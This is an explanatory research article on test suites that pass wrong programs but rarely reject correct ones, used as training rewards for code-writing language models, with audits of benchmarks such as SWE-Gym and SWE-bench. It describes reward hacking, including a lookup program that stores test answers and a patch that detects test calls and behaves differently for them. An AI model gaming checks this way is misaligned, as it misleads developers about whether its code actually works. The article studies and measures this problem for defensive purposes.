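# Test suites that accept wrong programs but never reject correct ones, as rewards for code-writing AI

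## What does it mean for tests to err in only one direction?

A test suite is a finite set of checks on a program. Each check runs the program on an input and compares its output with an expected answer, and the program passes if every check succeeds. A program can pass and still be incorrect, because a correct program meets its specification (the statement of what it should do) on every valid input, and most programs have far more valid inputs than any test suite can check.

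Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use test suites to train language models that write code. The model writes programs, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the programs that passed more likely in future. This is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on rewards from automatic checks. Any error in the tests then becomes an error in what the model learns. A suite can pass a wrong program (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a wrongful rejection). One-sided tests have false passes but no wrongful rejections.

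### A function with three tests

The median of a list of numbers is the middle value when the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Suppose a suite for a median function has three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [4, 1, 3, 2] should give 2.5. The table shows what four programs return on those lists and on a fourth list that no test covers.

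| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [5] | [4, 1, 3, 2] | Passes? | Untested: [9, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list, then takes the middle | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | yes | 2 (right) |
| Takes the middle without sorting | 1 | 5 | 2 | no | 1 (wrong) |
| Takes the mean | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | yes | 4 (wrong) |
| Looks up three stored answers, otherwise returns 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | yes | 0 (wrong) |

The sorting program is correct, and the program that skips the sorting fails two of the tests. The mean program and the lookup program are both false passes, so the suite gives them the same result as the correct program. They look very different to a human reader, because someone could write the mean program by honest mistake, while the lookup program makes no attempt at the task.

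Let C be the set of correct programs for a task, and P the set of programs that pass its tests. The tests are one-sided when every program in C is also in P. Every program that fails is then wrong, and the false passes are the programs in P that are not in C. A false pass leaves the tests unchanged, so it differs from a program that alters the test harness, the code that runs the checks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) discusses that failure as reward tampering.

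The test reward is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is 1 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. With one-sided tests, the test reward is never below the true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes training under this assumption and calls false passes "hacks".

One-sidedness alone is a weak property, because a suite with no tests passes every program and so never rejects a correct one. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) made a similar objection to an earlier theory of testing, which required correct programs to pass but set no requirement for wrong ones.

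### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A program that meets its specification gives an acceptable answer on every valid input, including the few that the tests use. A program that fails a test is therefore wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong on an untested input. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats passing programs as "non-falsified" candidates, and reports that between a fifth and two thirds of such candidates were wrong on three collections of coding problems.

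In the classic statement of this point, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none. His example was a hardware multiplier for 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of factors, or about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that to show convincingly that a mechanism is correct, one has to examine its internal structure rather than rely on sampled inputs and outputs.

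The remark is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by testing all of them. A multiplier for two-bit numbers, for example, has 16 pairs of factors, so 16 tests would cover it. The 27-bit multiplier also has finitely many inputs, but testing them all would take too long. The median takes lists of any length, so its inputs could not all be tested however much time was available.

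The argument from necessary conditions holds only if each test accepts every output that the specification allows. Staats and colleagues give an example where this fails. A test expects the answer 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, even though that is accurate enough for the program's purpose. The median suite would have a similar problem if its specification allowed either of the two middle values for lists of even length. Both 2 and 3 would then be correct answers for [4, 1, 3, 2], and the third test would reject them both. So whether a suite errs in only one direction depends on how well it fits its specification.

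Researchers use "sound" in two conflicting ways when they describe tests. Staats and colleagues call a check "complete" if correct behavior always passes it, and "sound" if whatever passes it is correct. Researchers who think of tests as tools for reporting bugs often call a suite "sound" if every failure it reports is a real fault. A suite that accepts some wrong programs but never rejects correct ones is therefore "complete" in the first usage and "sound" in the second. The terms "false pass" and "wrongful rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

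### The pass rate as a ceiling

A language model can write different programs for the same task. A policy, here usually a language model, gives each possible program a probability for each task. The base policy is the model before any optimization against the tests. Suppose a base policy, asked for a median function, writes the sorting program with probability 0.50, the mean program with 0.20, the lookup program with 0.05, and the program that skips the sorting with 0.25.

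Three probabilities describe such a policy:

- The pass rate, J_test, is the probability that a program from the policy passes. It is also the average test reward.
- Correctness, J_true, is the probability that a program from the policy is correct. It is also the average true reward.
- The false-pass rate, F, is the probability that a program from the policy is a false pass.

To get J_test, add up the probabilities of all the programs in P. Every program in P is either correct or a false pass, so the sum splits in two. The false passes contribute F. The correct programs in P contribute the whole of J_true, because with one-sided tests no correct program lies outside P. Hence

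J_test = J_true + F.

In the example, 0.75 = 0.50 + 0.25. Since F is a probability, it cannot be negative, so correctness (J_true) can never exceed the pass rate (J_test). This also holds for averages over many tasks, because it holds for each task. But the pass rate gives no lower bound on correctness, since a policy that wrote only the lookup program would have a pass rate of 1 and a correctness of 0.

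When tests can also reject correct programs, the pass rate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on correctness. If a policy writes correct programs that fail the tests with probability W, and wrong programs that pass with probability F, then J_test = J_true − W + F. With J_true at 0.5, W at 0.3 and F at 0.1, the pass rate is 0.3, well below J_true.

A policy's precision, s = J_true / J_test, is the share of its passing programs that are correct. In the median example, it is two thirds. The tests measure J_test, but they don't measure s or F. Measuring those requires an audit, an expensive check of whether a passing program is correct, such as a careful reading by an expert.

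### Tests as a training reward

A proxy is a reward that developers optimize in place of the one they care about, usually because they cannot compute the one they care about. In code generation, the test reward is a proxy for the true reward. RLVR adjusts the policy to raise the average test reward. Moya and colleagues note that this average depends only on the total probability of passing, not on how that total divides between correct programs and false passes.

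In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, for example, the model writes a group of programs for the same task, and the algorithm scores each program against the others. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, a program's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes programs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

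Suppose that in a group of eight median programs, four sort the list, two compute the mean and two skip the sorting. The first six pass, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each failing program scores about −1.73. The update correctly pushes the model away from skipping the sort, but because the mean programs score the same as the sorting programs, it pushes the model equally hard toward a wrong method and a correct one.

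The identity does not determine how correctness changes over a training run. If the pass rate rises from 0.75 to 0.90, correctness may have risen from 0.50 to 0.65 with F unchanged at 0.25, or it may have fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 while F doubled to 0.50. A fall in true reward while the optimized reward keeps rising is called a Goodhart drop, after Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy tends to produce perverse results. If true reward levels off below its maximum without falling, it has reached a plateau.

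### Random error and fixed error

Some randomized algorithms also err in only one direction. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) gives a fast way to judge whether a large number n is prime. The algorithm picks a random smaller number b, the base, and checks conditions that every prime n satisfies. One is that b^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. With n = 15 and b = 2, the power is 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is certainly composite (not prime). Rabin calls such a base a witness. The base 14 is not a witness, because 15 satisfies every condition with it. The algorithm may therefore call a composite number prime, but it is always right when it calls a number composite.

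In Rabin's primality test, a base corresponds to a test input, and a witness corresponds to a failing test. For any composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses, so the chance that none of k random bases is a witness is below 1/4^k, or less than one in 2^100 for 50 bases. No comparable theorem covers wrong programs. A 27-bit multiplier could be wrong for just one pair of factors out of 18 quadrillion.

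Rabin's algorithm also draws new bases on every run. It may misjudge a composite number once and get it right the next time, and there is no number that it always misjudges. Because this error is random, repeating the test reduces the chance of a wrong answer.

Computer algebra systems, which do exact mathematics by machine, have often used a fixed list of bases instead. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* describes one of them, Axiom, whose first release always used the ten primes from 3 to 31. Ten random bases would wrongly pass a composite number less than one time in a million. But Jaeschke constructed a 29-digit composite number for which none of those ten primes is a witness, so the check accepts it as prime on every run. Davenport strengthened the algorithm enough to catch this number, but still expected that someone could construct another to defeat the new version as long as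 the list of bases stayed fixed.

A fixed test suite resembles Axiom's list. The program that computes the mean will pass the three tests for the median every time.

Suppose a noisy checker accepts every correct program and accepts any wrong program with probability 0.1, drawn afresh each time. Its average reward is J_true + 0.1 × (1 − J_true), which rises with correctness. This checker slows learning, but it still ranks policies correctly, and all wrong programs get the same average reward. Under the fixed suite, the mean program receives 1 every time and the program that skips the sorting receives 0. Two policies that are each correct half the time can therefore have pass rates of 0.5 and 1.0, depending on which wrong programs make up the other half. Because F can vary independently of correctness, the test reward and the true reward may be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues,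 meaning they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

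## How often do real tests accept wrong programs, and how often do they reject right ones?

In some settings, tests never reject correct programs because of how researchers define "correct". In others, this is an empirical claim, and audits from 2025 and 2026 show that it is often false, especially for tests from real software projects.

### Rejections that are right by construction

Many programming puzzles come with a few public tests and a larger hidden suite. If researchers count a program as correct when it passes the full suite, and that suite includes the public tests, then the public tests never reject a correct program. Any program that fails a public test also fails the full suite. Checks of conditions stated in the task are also one-sided. If a logic puzzle says that every person owns a different pet, an answer that gives two people the same pet is wrong.

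Xu and colleagues measured the errors of public tests, such constraint checks, and a language model that searches its own answers for mistakes. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any training against the checks. TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests contain coding problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and OlympiadBench contains competition math problems.

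| Collection | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests | public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic | constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | the model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

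The 100% entries follow from the definitions. The language model has no such guarantee against rejecting correct answers, and 4.2% of the answers it rejected were correct. But it rejected few answers overall, and the figures imply that it rejected only about half a percent of the correct ones. It was therefore nearly one-sided in practice, though it accepted seven of every eight wrong answers.

The public tests caught roughly nine in ten wrong programs on both TACO and CodeContests, yet the share of passing programs that were wrong was three times as high on TACO. Most of the difference comes from how often the model was right. The figures imply that about 25 of every 100 programs for CodeContests were correct. About 6.5 of the 75 wrong ones passed, making up 20.7% of the 31.5 passes. On TACO, only about 6 in 100 programs were correct, and about 11 of the 94 wrong ones passed. The precision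 of a test suite therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and the same suite can have a much lower precision on a weak model's programs than on a strong model's.

Audits measure false passes in three ways, which can give very different figures for the same tests. Some report the share of wrong programs that pass, some report the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 − s), and some report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program.

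### Puzzles with exact specifications

A more complete test suite still only approximates the specification, and it may be wrong. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.72 million contestants' submissions, each with a known verdict, against the tests for 10,166 CodeContests problems. For more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

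One cause was invalid inputs. Many tests in CodeContests were made by randomly altering existing ones, and only 67.1% of these generated tests met the constraints in the problem statement. For example, a topological sort orders items so that each comes after the items it depends on. If the input contains a circular dependency, no such order exists, and a correct program may crash or print anything.

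The other cause was that some problems have several valid outputs. A set of n items can have up to n! valid topological orders, so a test that stores one of them rejects programs that print a different one. Wang and colleagues replaced stored answers with checkers, which are programs that read the input and the output and check whether the output is valid.

Puzzle authors can avoid both problems because a contest statement specifies which inputs are legal and which outputs are acceptable, without prescribing how the program works internally. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, treats each test suite as a classifier of correct and incorrect programs, and reports that its suites accept every correct solution its builders collected and reject every incorrect one. This is strong evidence that wrongful rejections are rare, but weaker evidence that false passes are, since a new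 model can make mistakes that appear in none of the collected solutions.

Even expert test suites accept some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and ran the tests on 20,375 programs the site had accepted. One agent's tests showed that 589 of those programs (2.9%) were wrong, and the tests from five agents together showed that 906 (4.4%) were. These are minimums, since other tests might expose more.

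The auditors counted a failure only if the input was legal and the expected output matched the consensus of accepted solutions. The legality check removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, leaving 906. For one agent, a wider vote among accepted solutions overturned 125 failures because the original expected output disagreed with the majority. If the auditors had skipped these checks, the new tests would have rejected many programs without valid evidence that they were wrong.

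Xie and colleagues left out problems with several valid answers, and they did not count programs as wrong for being slow. Whether a slow program is wrong depends on what the problem's author intended, which the auditors could not determine. Time limits can cause tests to reject correct programs even when the problem is well specified. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests to 257 problems, which cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. But some of the new inputs were so large that solutions already verified as correct ran out of time.

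Flaky tests can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next, so they reject some correct programs at random. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on tests for security flaws, reports that limits on running time and memory sometimes failed the fix that developers had adopted. It proposes instead checking for a refusal or limiting the amount of work the program does, since neither depends on how busy the machine is.

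### The SWE-Gym audit

Task descriptions from real software projects specify much less of the required behavior. SWE-Gym is a collection of training tasks from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the tests from the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests. People who build such collections check that the developers' own fix, called the reference fix, passes the tests and that the original code fails them. This check doesn't establish whether other correct fixes would pass.

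Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, searched SWE-Gym for both kinds of error, and counted an error only if running code reproduced it. Their search for wrongful rejections had three steps:

1. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated every assertion (a single check inside a test) that a fix had to turn from failing to passing.
2. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, each model wrote an alternative fix. It followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail.
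3. The models ran the tests on these alternatives. A task counted as flawed if a suspect assertion rejected an alternative that the model behind it considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

The models also reviewed and debated each other's fixes on 374 tasks, mostly because the ratings conflicted or were uncertain. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

The models judged 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts. About half of the verdicts involved behavior that the issue did not ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

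One task was to add a warning that a feature of the data library pandas would soon be removed. The issue did not give the wording, but the test accepted only the developers' exact text. In another task, software that imitates Amazon's cloud services failed to raise an error when a user removed a permission that did not exist. The issue specified the type of error but not its message, which the test also checked. A base model failed this task in all eight attempts. After the auditors added one sentence stating the message, the model passed seven of eight.

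This kind of repair is good evidence because it does not rely on anyone's opinion of what is reasonable. The base model's passes out of eight rose by an average of 2.1 across 154 repaired tasks, but did not rise across 92 tasks that the auditors remeasured without changing.

Human checks supported the verdicts but suggest that 55% may be too high. Two authors who did not know the verdicts examined 45 suspect assertions, and both concluded that 33 of them tested something that neither the issue nor the code determined. If the same proportion held for all the verdicts, roughly 40% of tasks would be flawed. The auditors seem to have missed few flaws, since a closer look at 79 randomly chosen tasks that they had cleared turned up only two.

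To measure false passes, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches (code changes) written by a base model that passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both AI models called it incorrect and a script confirmed this by giving the same output for the original code and the reference fix but a different output for the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. One of them ignored an argument called `into`, which no test used.

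The rule is conservative because it detects only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. Another 37.3% of the patches were undetermined, so the share that was wrong could be well over half. The lower figure is also somewhat uncertain, since of the 15 "wrong" verdicts the two human labelers examined, one agreed with only 10 and the other with 12.

### OpenAI's audits of screened benchmarks

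Human screening does not reliably remove these flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

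In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a valid solution without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one pull request, and the benchmark tested all three but described only one.

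OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues also found flaws concentrated where the model failed, with tests rejecting correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved but only 20% of those it sometimes solved.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. In one review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

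According to OpenAI, much of the strictness arises because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do. The reviews also looked for tests that check too little. The AI-assisted review found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers named it as the most common issue in 9.4%.

### How many wrong patches pass?

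Reviewers who read a test suite may overlook wrong programs that would pass it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write such programs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model succeeded on a task if the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one additional input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One patch detected calls from the test functions and changed its behavior only for those calls.

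The audit needed the comparison with the reference fix. An earlier version without it put the first figure at 28.6% (14 tasks), but on three of those tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the reference fix itself. The attacking models had also seen part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that differs from the reference fix is also not always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates from 22.4% to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and from 57.8% to 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. On R2E-Gym, another collection of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

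These rates describe what the tests permit, but a model that is not trying to cheat may rarely write such patches. So Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train two open coding agents. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 patches in one training set to be wrong, and 5.4% of 485 in the other.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate. An AI agent read each task's requirements and wrote tests for those that a passing attempt might violate. The researchers kept only tests that the reference fix passed, and a second agent discarded any that checked for something the task didn't require. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests.

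DeepSWE is the only benchmark that both audits covered. Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts there, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The audits examined different attempts, but their different standards of proof probably explain much of the gap. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a stated requirement. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 of those, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Running the code can show that two patches differ, but someone still has to judge whether the difference violates the task.

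Yao and colleagues also assume that the original tests check only what the task requires, and so never reject a correct program. Their correction lowers the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2% by removing wrong programs that passed, but it doesn't restore correct programs that failed. On benchmarks whose tests reject many correct programs, the corrected rate could be too low.

### The definition of true reward

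So far the true reward has been all or nothing. If it is instead the fraction of valid inputs that a program handles correctly, the test reward can be higher or lower than the true reward. A median program that returns 0 for every one-element list, but is right on all other lists, could earn a true reward of 0.99 or more. Its test reward is 0 because it fails the test that expects [5] to give 5. The lookup program has a test reward of 1 and a true reward close to 0.

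With randomly chosen test inputs, the inequality reverses on average. A program that is right on a fraction p of inputs passes k independent random tests with probability p^k, which is never more than p. For p = 0.99 and k = 100, it is about 0.37. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, its average over random tests is exactly p, though the score from any particular suite can be too high or too low.

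A stricter definition of correctness, by contrast, preserves the inequality. Suppose the true reward is 1 only for correct programs that are also secure, or also easy to maintain. These programs are a subset of C, the correct programs, so they all still pass if the tests are one-sided. Correct programs that don't meet the added requirement become false passes.

In the median example, the base policy writes the sorting program with probability 0.50. Suppose half of those programs sort the caller's list in place, and the new definition forbids this. J_true falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and F rises from 0.25 to 0.50, while J_test stays at 0.75. Precision falls from two thirds to one third, although neither the programs nor the tests have changed.

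The inequality holds only if the extra demand is a further condition that a program must meet. If the true reward instead gave partial credit for readable code, a readable program with one bug could earn more from the true reward than from the tests.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives examples of the stricter standard. AppWorld is a benchmark in which AI agents operate simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich altered a correct run so that it sent one request twice, and the tests passed it. Repeating the last action this way produced a confirmed false pass in 6 of 48 tasks.

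WorkArena is a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. When its verifier ran once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 runs that also filled in an unrequested field. Across the two benchmarks, none of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work led to a confirmed false pass. The results therefore contain no confirmed errors if a correct run only has to make the requested change, but 42 if it must also leave everything else alone. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts do not estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

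The number of wrongful rejections also depends on how a correct fix is defined. Zhang and colleagues define it by the issue that the model sees. They consider a test like the pandas one, which demands the developers' exact warning, fair for protecting the project against later changes but a wrong label for training, because the model can't know the required text. If a correct fix had to behave exactly like the developers' own, the pandas test would reject only wrong programs, but the reward would partly measure how well a model guesses or remembers the developers' choices. Zhang and colleagues' definition is therefore better for studying what a model learns.

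### Where the one-sided model fits

The one-sided model holds exactly when researchers judge public tests against a suite that contains them, and when tests check only conditions that the task states. It is a good approximation for programming puzzles if their builders validate the inputs, use checkers where several outputs are valid, and set generous time limits. For repository issues, it is reasonable only after an audit. Zhang and colleagues released 1,087 SWE-Gym tasks that passed their audit, 184 of them with repaired issue text. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in AI use.

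For other repository tasks, the formula with wrongful rejections, J_test = J_true − W + F, is safer. The share of flawed tasks does not determine W, the probability that the policy writes a correct program that fails, because an assertion about exact wording may reject nearly every correct fix, while one about a rare case may reject hardly any. Zhang and colleagues partially measured W in their own training runs. On 20 flawed tasks that the base model sometimes solved, they removed the suspect assertions and reran the tests on programs that had failed, and 30% of those programs then passed. Some of these may have been wrong in ways that the remaining tests missed, but W on such tasks is probably too large to ignore.

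## Can a policy score higher on one-sided tests and still be worse?

A policy can score higher on one-sided tests and still be worse. Suppose one policy writes a correct program with probability 0.50, a wrong program that passes with probability 0.10, and a wrong program that fails with probability 0.40. For a second policy, these probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The second policy's programs pass more often (0.80 against 0.60) but are correct less often (0.45 against 0.50). A developer who compared pass rates would choose the worse policy, even though the tests never rejected a correct program.

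Whether a policy can score higher on one-sided tests and still be worse depends on which policies are being compared. This is almost always possible when any policy is allowed, but some narrower sets of policies rule it out.

### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse and colleagues define four terms, each relative to a set of policies:

- Two rewards are hackable if the set contains a pair of policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. If it contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.
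- Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, with the same ties.
- A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same average reward.
- One reward is a simplification of another if it turns some of the other's strict rankings into ties, without reversing any ranking or breaking any tie.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always follows a fixed plan. A plan that scores higher on the owner's reward gains at least one point from those two rooms and loses at most one point for the kitchen, so it is never worse overall, and the two rewards are unhackable. They become hackable if the owner rewards only the attic, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher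 than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it cleans fewer rooms.

The first result holds only when the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans both the attic and the kitchen, on 50% of days. The first averages 0.6 points a day on both rewards. The second averages 0.5 on the owner's reward but 1.0 on the true reward. The rewards for two rooms and for three rooms therefore become hackable once the robot can act at random.

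Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for some policy in the set, every policy close enough to it is also in the set. On such a set, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The set of all policies meets this condition. So if a proxy ranks policies at all, and ranks them even slightly differently from a non-trivial true reward, some policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another.

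The proof relies on average reward being linear. For a single task, the average is the sum of each program's probability times its reward, so moving probability from one program to another changes it at a constant rate. The policies that share an average reward therefore form a flat surface, and each of the two rewards has one such surface through any given policy. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the nearby policies into four regions, and moving into one of these raises the first average reward and lowers the second. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide. By linearity, any two policies that tie under one reward then also tie under the other, so the rankings are either identical or exactly opposite, and opposite rankings are hackable. For tasks with many steps, the same argument works with the average number of times that a policy takes each action in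 each state in place of program probabilities.

By Corollary 2, the problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training should not produce bad ones. The set of policies whose reward is within some fixed distance of the best possible still contains an open set, however small the distance. So does the set of almost deterministic policies, which in every situation choose one action with at least some fixed probability below 1.

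### Three outcomes for a program

With one-sided tests, a program is either correct, a false pass or rejected. For one task, the two rewards depend only on the probabilities of these three outcomes, which add up to 1. The pass rate is 1 minus the probability of rejection, and correctness is the probability that the program is correct. Two policies can match on either measure and differ on the other, so the rewards are not equivalent and, by Theorem 1, are hackable.

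We can also construct a reversal from any policy that sometimes writes correct programs and sometimes writes rejected ones. Shifting a little probability from correct programs to false passes lowers correctness without changing the pass rate. Then shifting a little from rejected programs to false passes raises the pass rate without changing correctness. In the opening example, the first shift is 0.05 and the second is 0.20.

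All three outcomes have to be possible. If the policy can't write a false pass, the two rewards are identical. If it can't write a rejected program, the pass rate is always 1. If it can't write a correct program, the true reward is always 0.

Corollary 2 implies that even when pass rates are high, the policy with the higher pass rate can be correct less often. Suppose one policy writes a correct program with probability 0.95, a wrong program that passes with probability 0.04, and a wrong program that fails with probability 0.01. For a second policy, these probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The second policy has a higher pass rate (0.999 versus 0.990), but it writes correct programs five percentage points less often.

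### What one-sidedness adds

Theorem 1 applies to the test reward as it does to any other proxy, but one-sidedness also shows how a reversal can happen. For every policy, J_test = J_true + F, where J_test is the pass rate, J_true is correctness and F is the false-pass rate. A higher pass rate therefore comes with lower correctness exactly when F rises by more than J_test. In the opening example, J_test rises by 0.20 and F by 0.25, so correctness falls by 0.05.

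Every reversal on one-sided tests thus requires extra false passes, and the increase in F equals the gain in the pass rate plus the loss in correctness. So if a new policy has a higher pass rate than an old one, any drop in correctness must be smaller than the new policy's false-pass rate. For example, if developers audit the new policy and find that it writes false passes with probability 0.03, its correctness is less than three percentage points below that of any policy with a lower pass rate. They don't need to audit the older policies to know this.

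Moya and colleagues derive the same condition for a policy that changes continuously during training, using the share of passing programs that are wrong, or false passes. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever the loss from a growing share of false passes outweighs the gain from a higher pass rate. Whether training moves a policy in that direction depends on the optimization method.

If tests can also reject correct programs, a worse policy can score higher even when no wrong program passes. Suppose a task is to add a warning, and the test accepts only the developers' exact wording, as in the pandas task from SWE-Gym. One policy writes a correct program with probability 0.60, but two thirds of its correct programs use different wording and fail, so its pass rate is 0.20. Another policy writes a correct program with probability 0.30 and always uses the developers' wording, perhaps because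 it has memorized the project's code. Its pass rate is 0.30, which is higher than the first policy's even though it is correct half as often.

An audit of passing programs wouldn't reveal this problem, because all of them are correct and both policies therefore have a precision of 1. When tests can reject correct programs, the general condition is that F minus W rises by more than J_test does, where W is the probability of writing a correct program that fails. To measure W, auditors would have to examine the failing programs too.

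### Comparisons between a few fixed policies

Theorem 1 says nothing about finite sets of policies. For any such set, as long as at least two policies in it behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. One-sided tests provide an example. Suppose there is one task, and each policy always writes the same program. Each policy then has one of three results:

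| Program | Test reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| False pass | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 |

If one program gets a higher test reward than another, the first passed the tests and the second failed. Because the tests never reject a correct program, the second program is wrong and can't have the higher true reward. The two rewards are therefore unhackable.

The test reward gives false passes the same score as correct programs, while the true reward scores them lower. The test reward also scores false passes above rejected programs, even though both are wrong and get the same true reward. So neither reward is a coarser version of the other.

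This no longer holds with two tasks. Suppose one policy solves the first task and fails the tests on the second, while another writes wrong programs that pass the tests on both. The first policy averages 0.5 on both the test reward and the true reward, while the second averages 1 on the test reward and 0 on the true reward.

If each of two tasks can be solved, falsely passed or failed, there are nine deterministic policies and 36 pairs of them. The policy with two false passes solves neither task but scores higher than each of the two policies that solve one task and fail the other. These are the only two reversed pairs. But benchmarks have hundreds of tasks, which allow many more combinations, so setting a language model to give the same answer every time does little to prevent reversals.

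### Policies with similar precision

Correctness is the pass rate multiplied by precision, so if all policies have the same precision, the one with the highest pass rate is also correct most often. In that case, false passes inflate the policies' scores without changing their ranking.

Some evidence suggests that most coding systems benefit from weak tests. Rajan compared how often 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed hackable tasks, where an AI attacker had found a false pass, and other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. All but four submissions passed the hackable tasks more often, and the average gap was 28.6 percentage points. Most of the gap arose because the other tasks included many that the attacker could not pass. A smaller gap remained when Rajan pooled three runs of the attacker and compared the hackable tasks only with other tasks that the attacker could pass.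 An advantage shared by nearly every system does not by itself rank a worse system above a better one.

Pass rates can still rank policies correctly when their precision differs, if the difference in pass rates is large enough. Suppose every policy in a comparison has a precision between a and b. A policy with pass rate p is then correct with probability at most bp, and one with a higher pass rate p′ is correct with probability at least ap′. If p′ is at least b/a times p, the second policy can't be worse.

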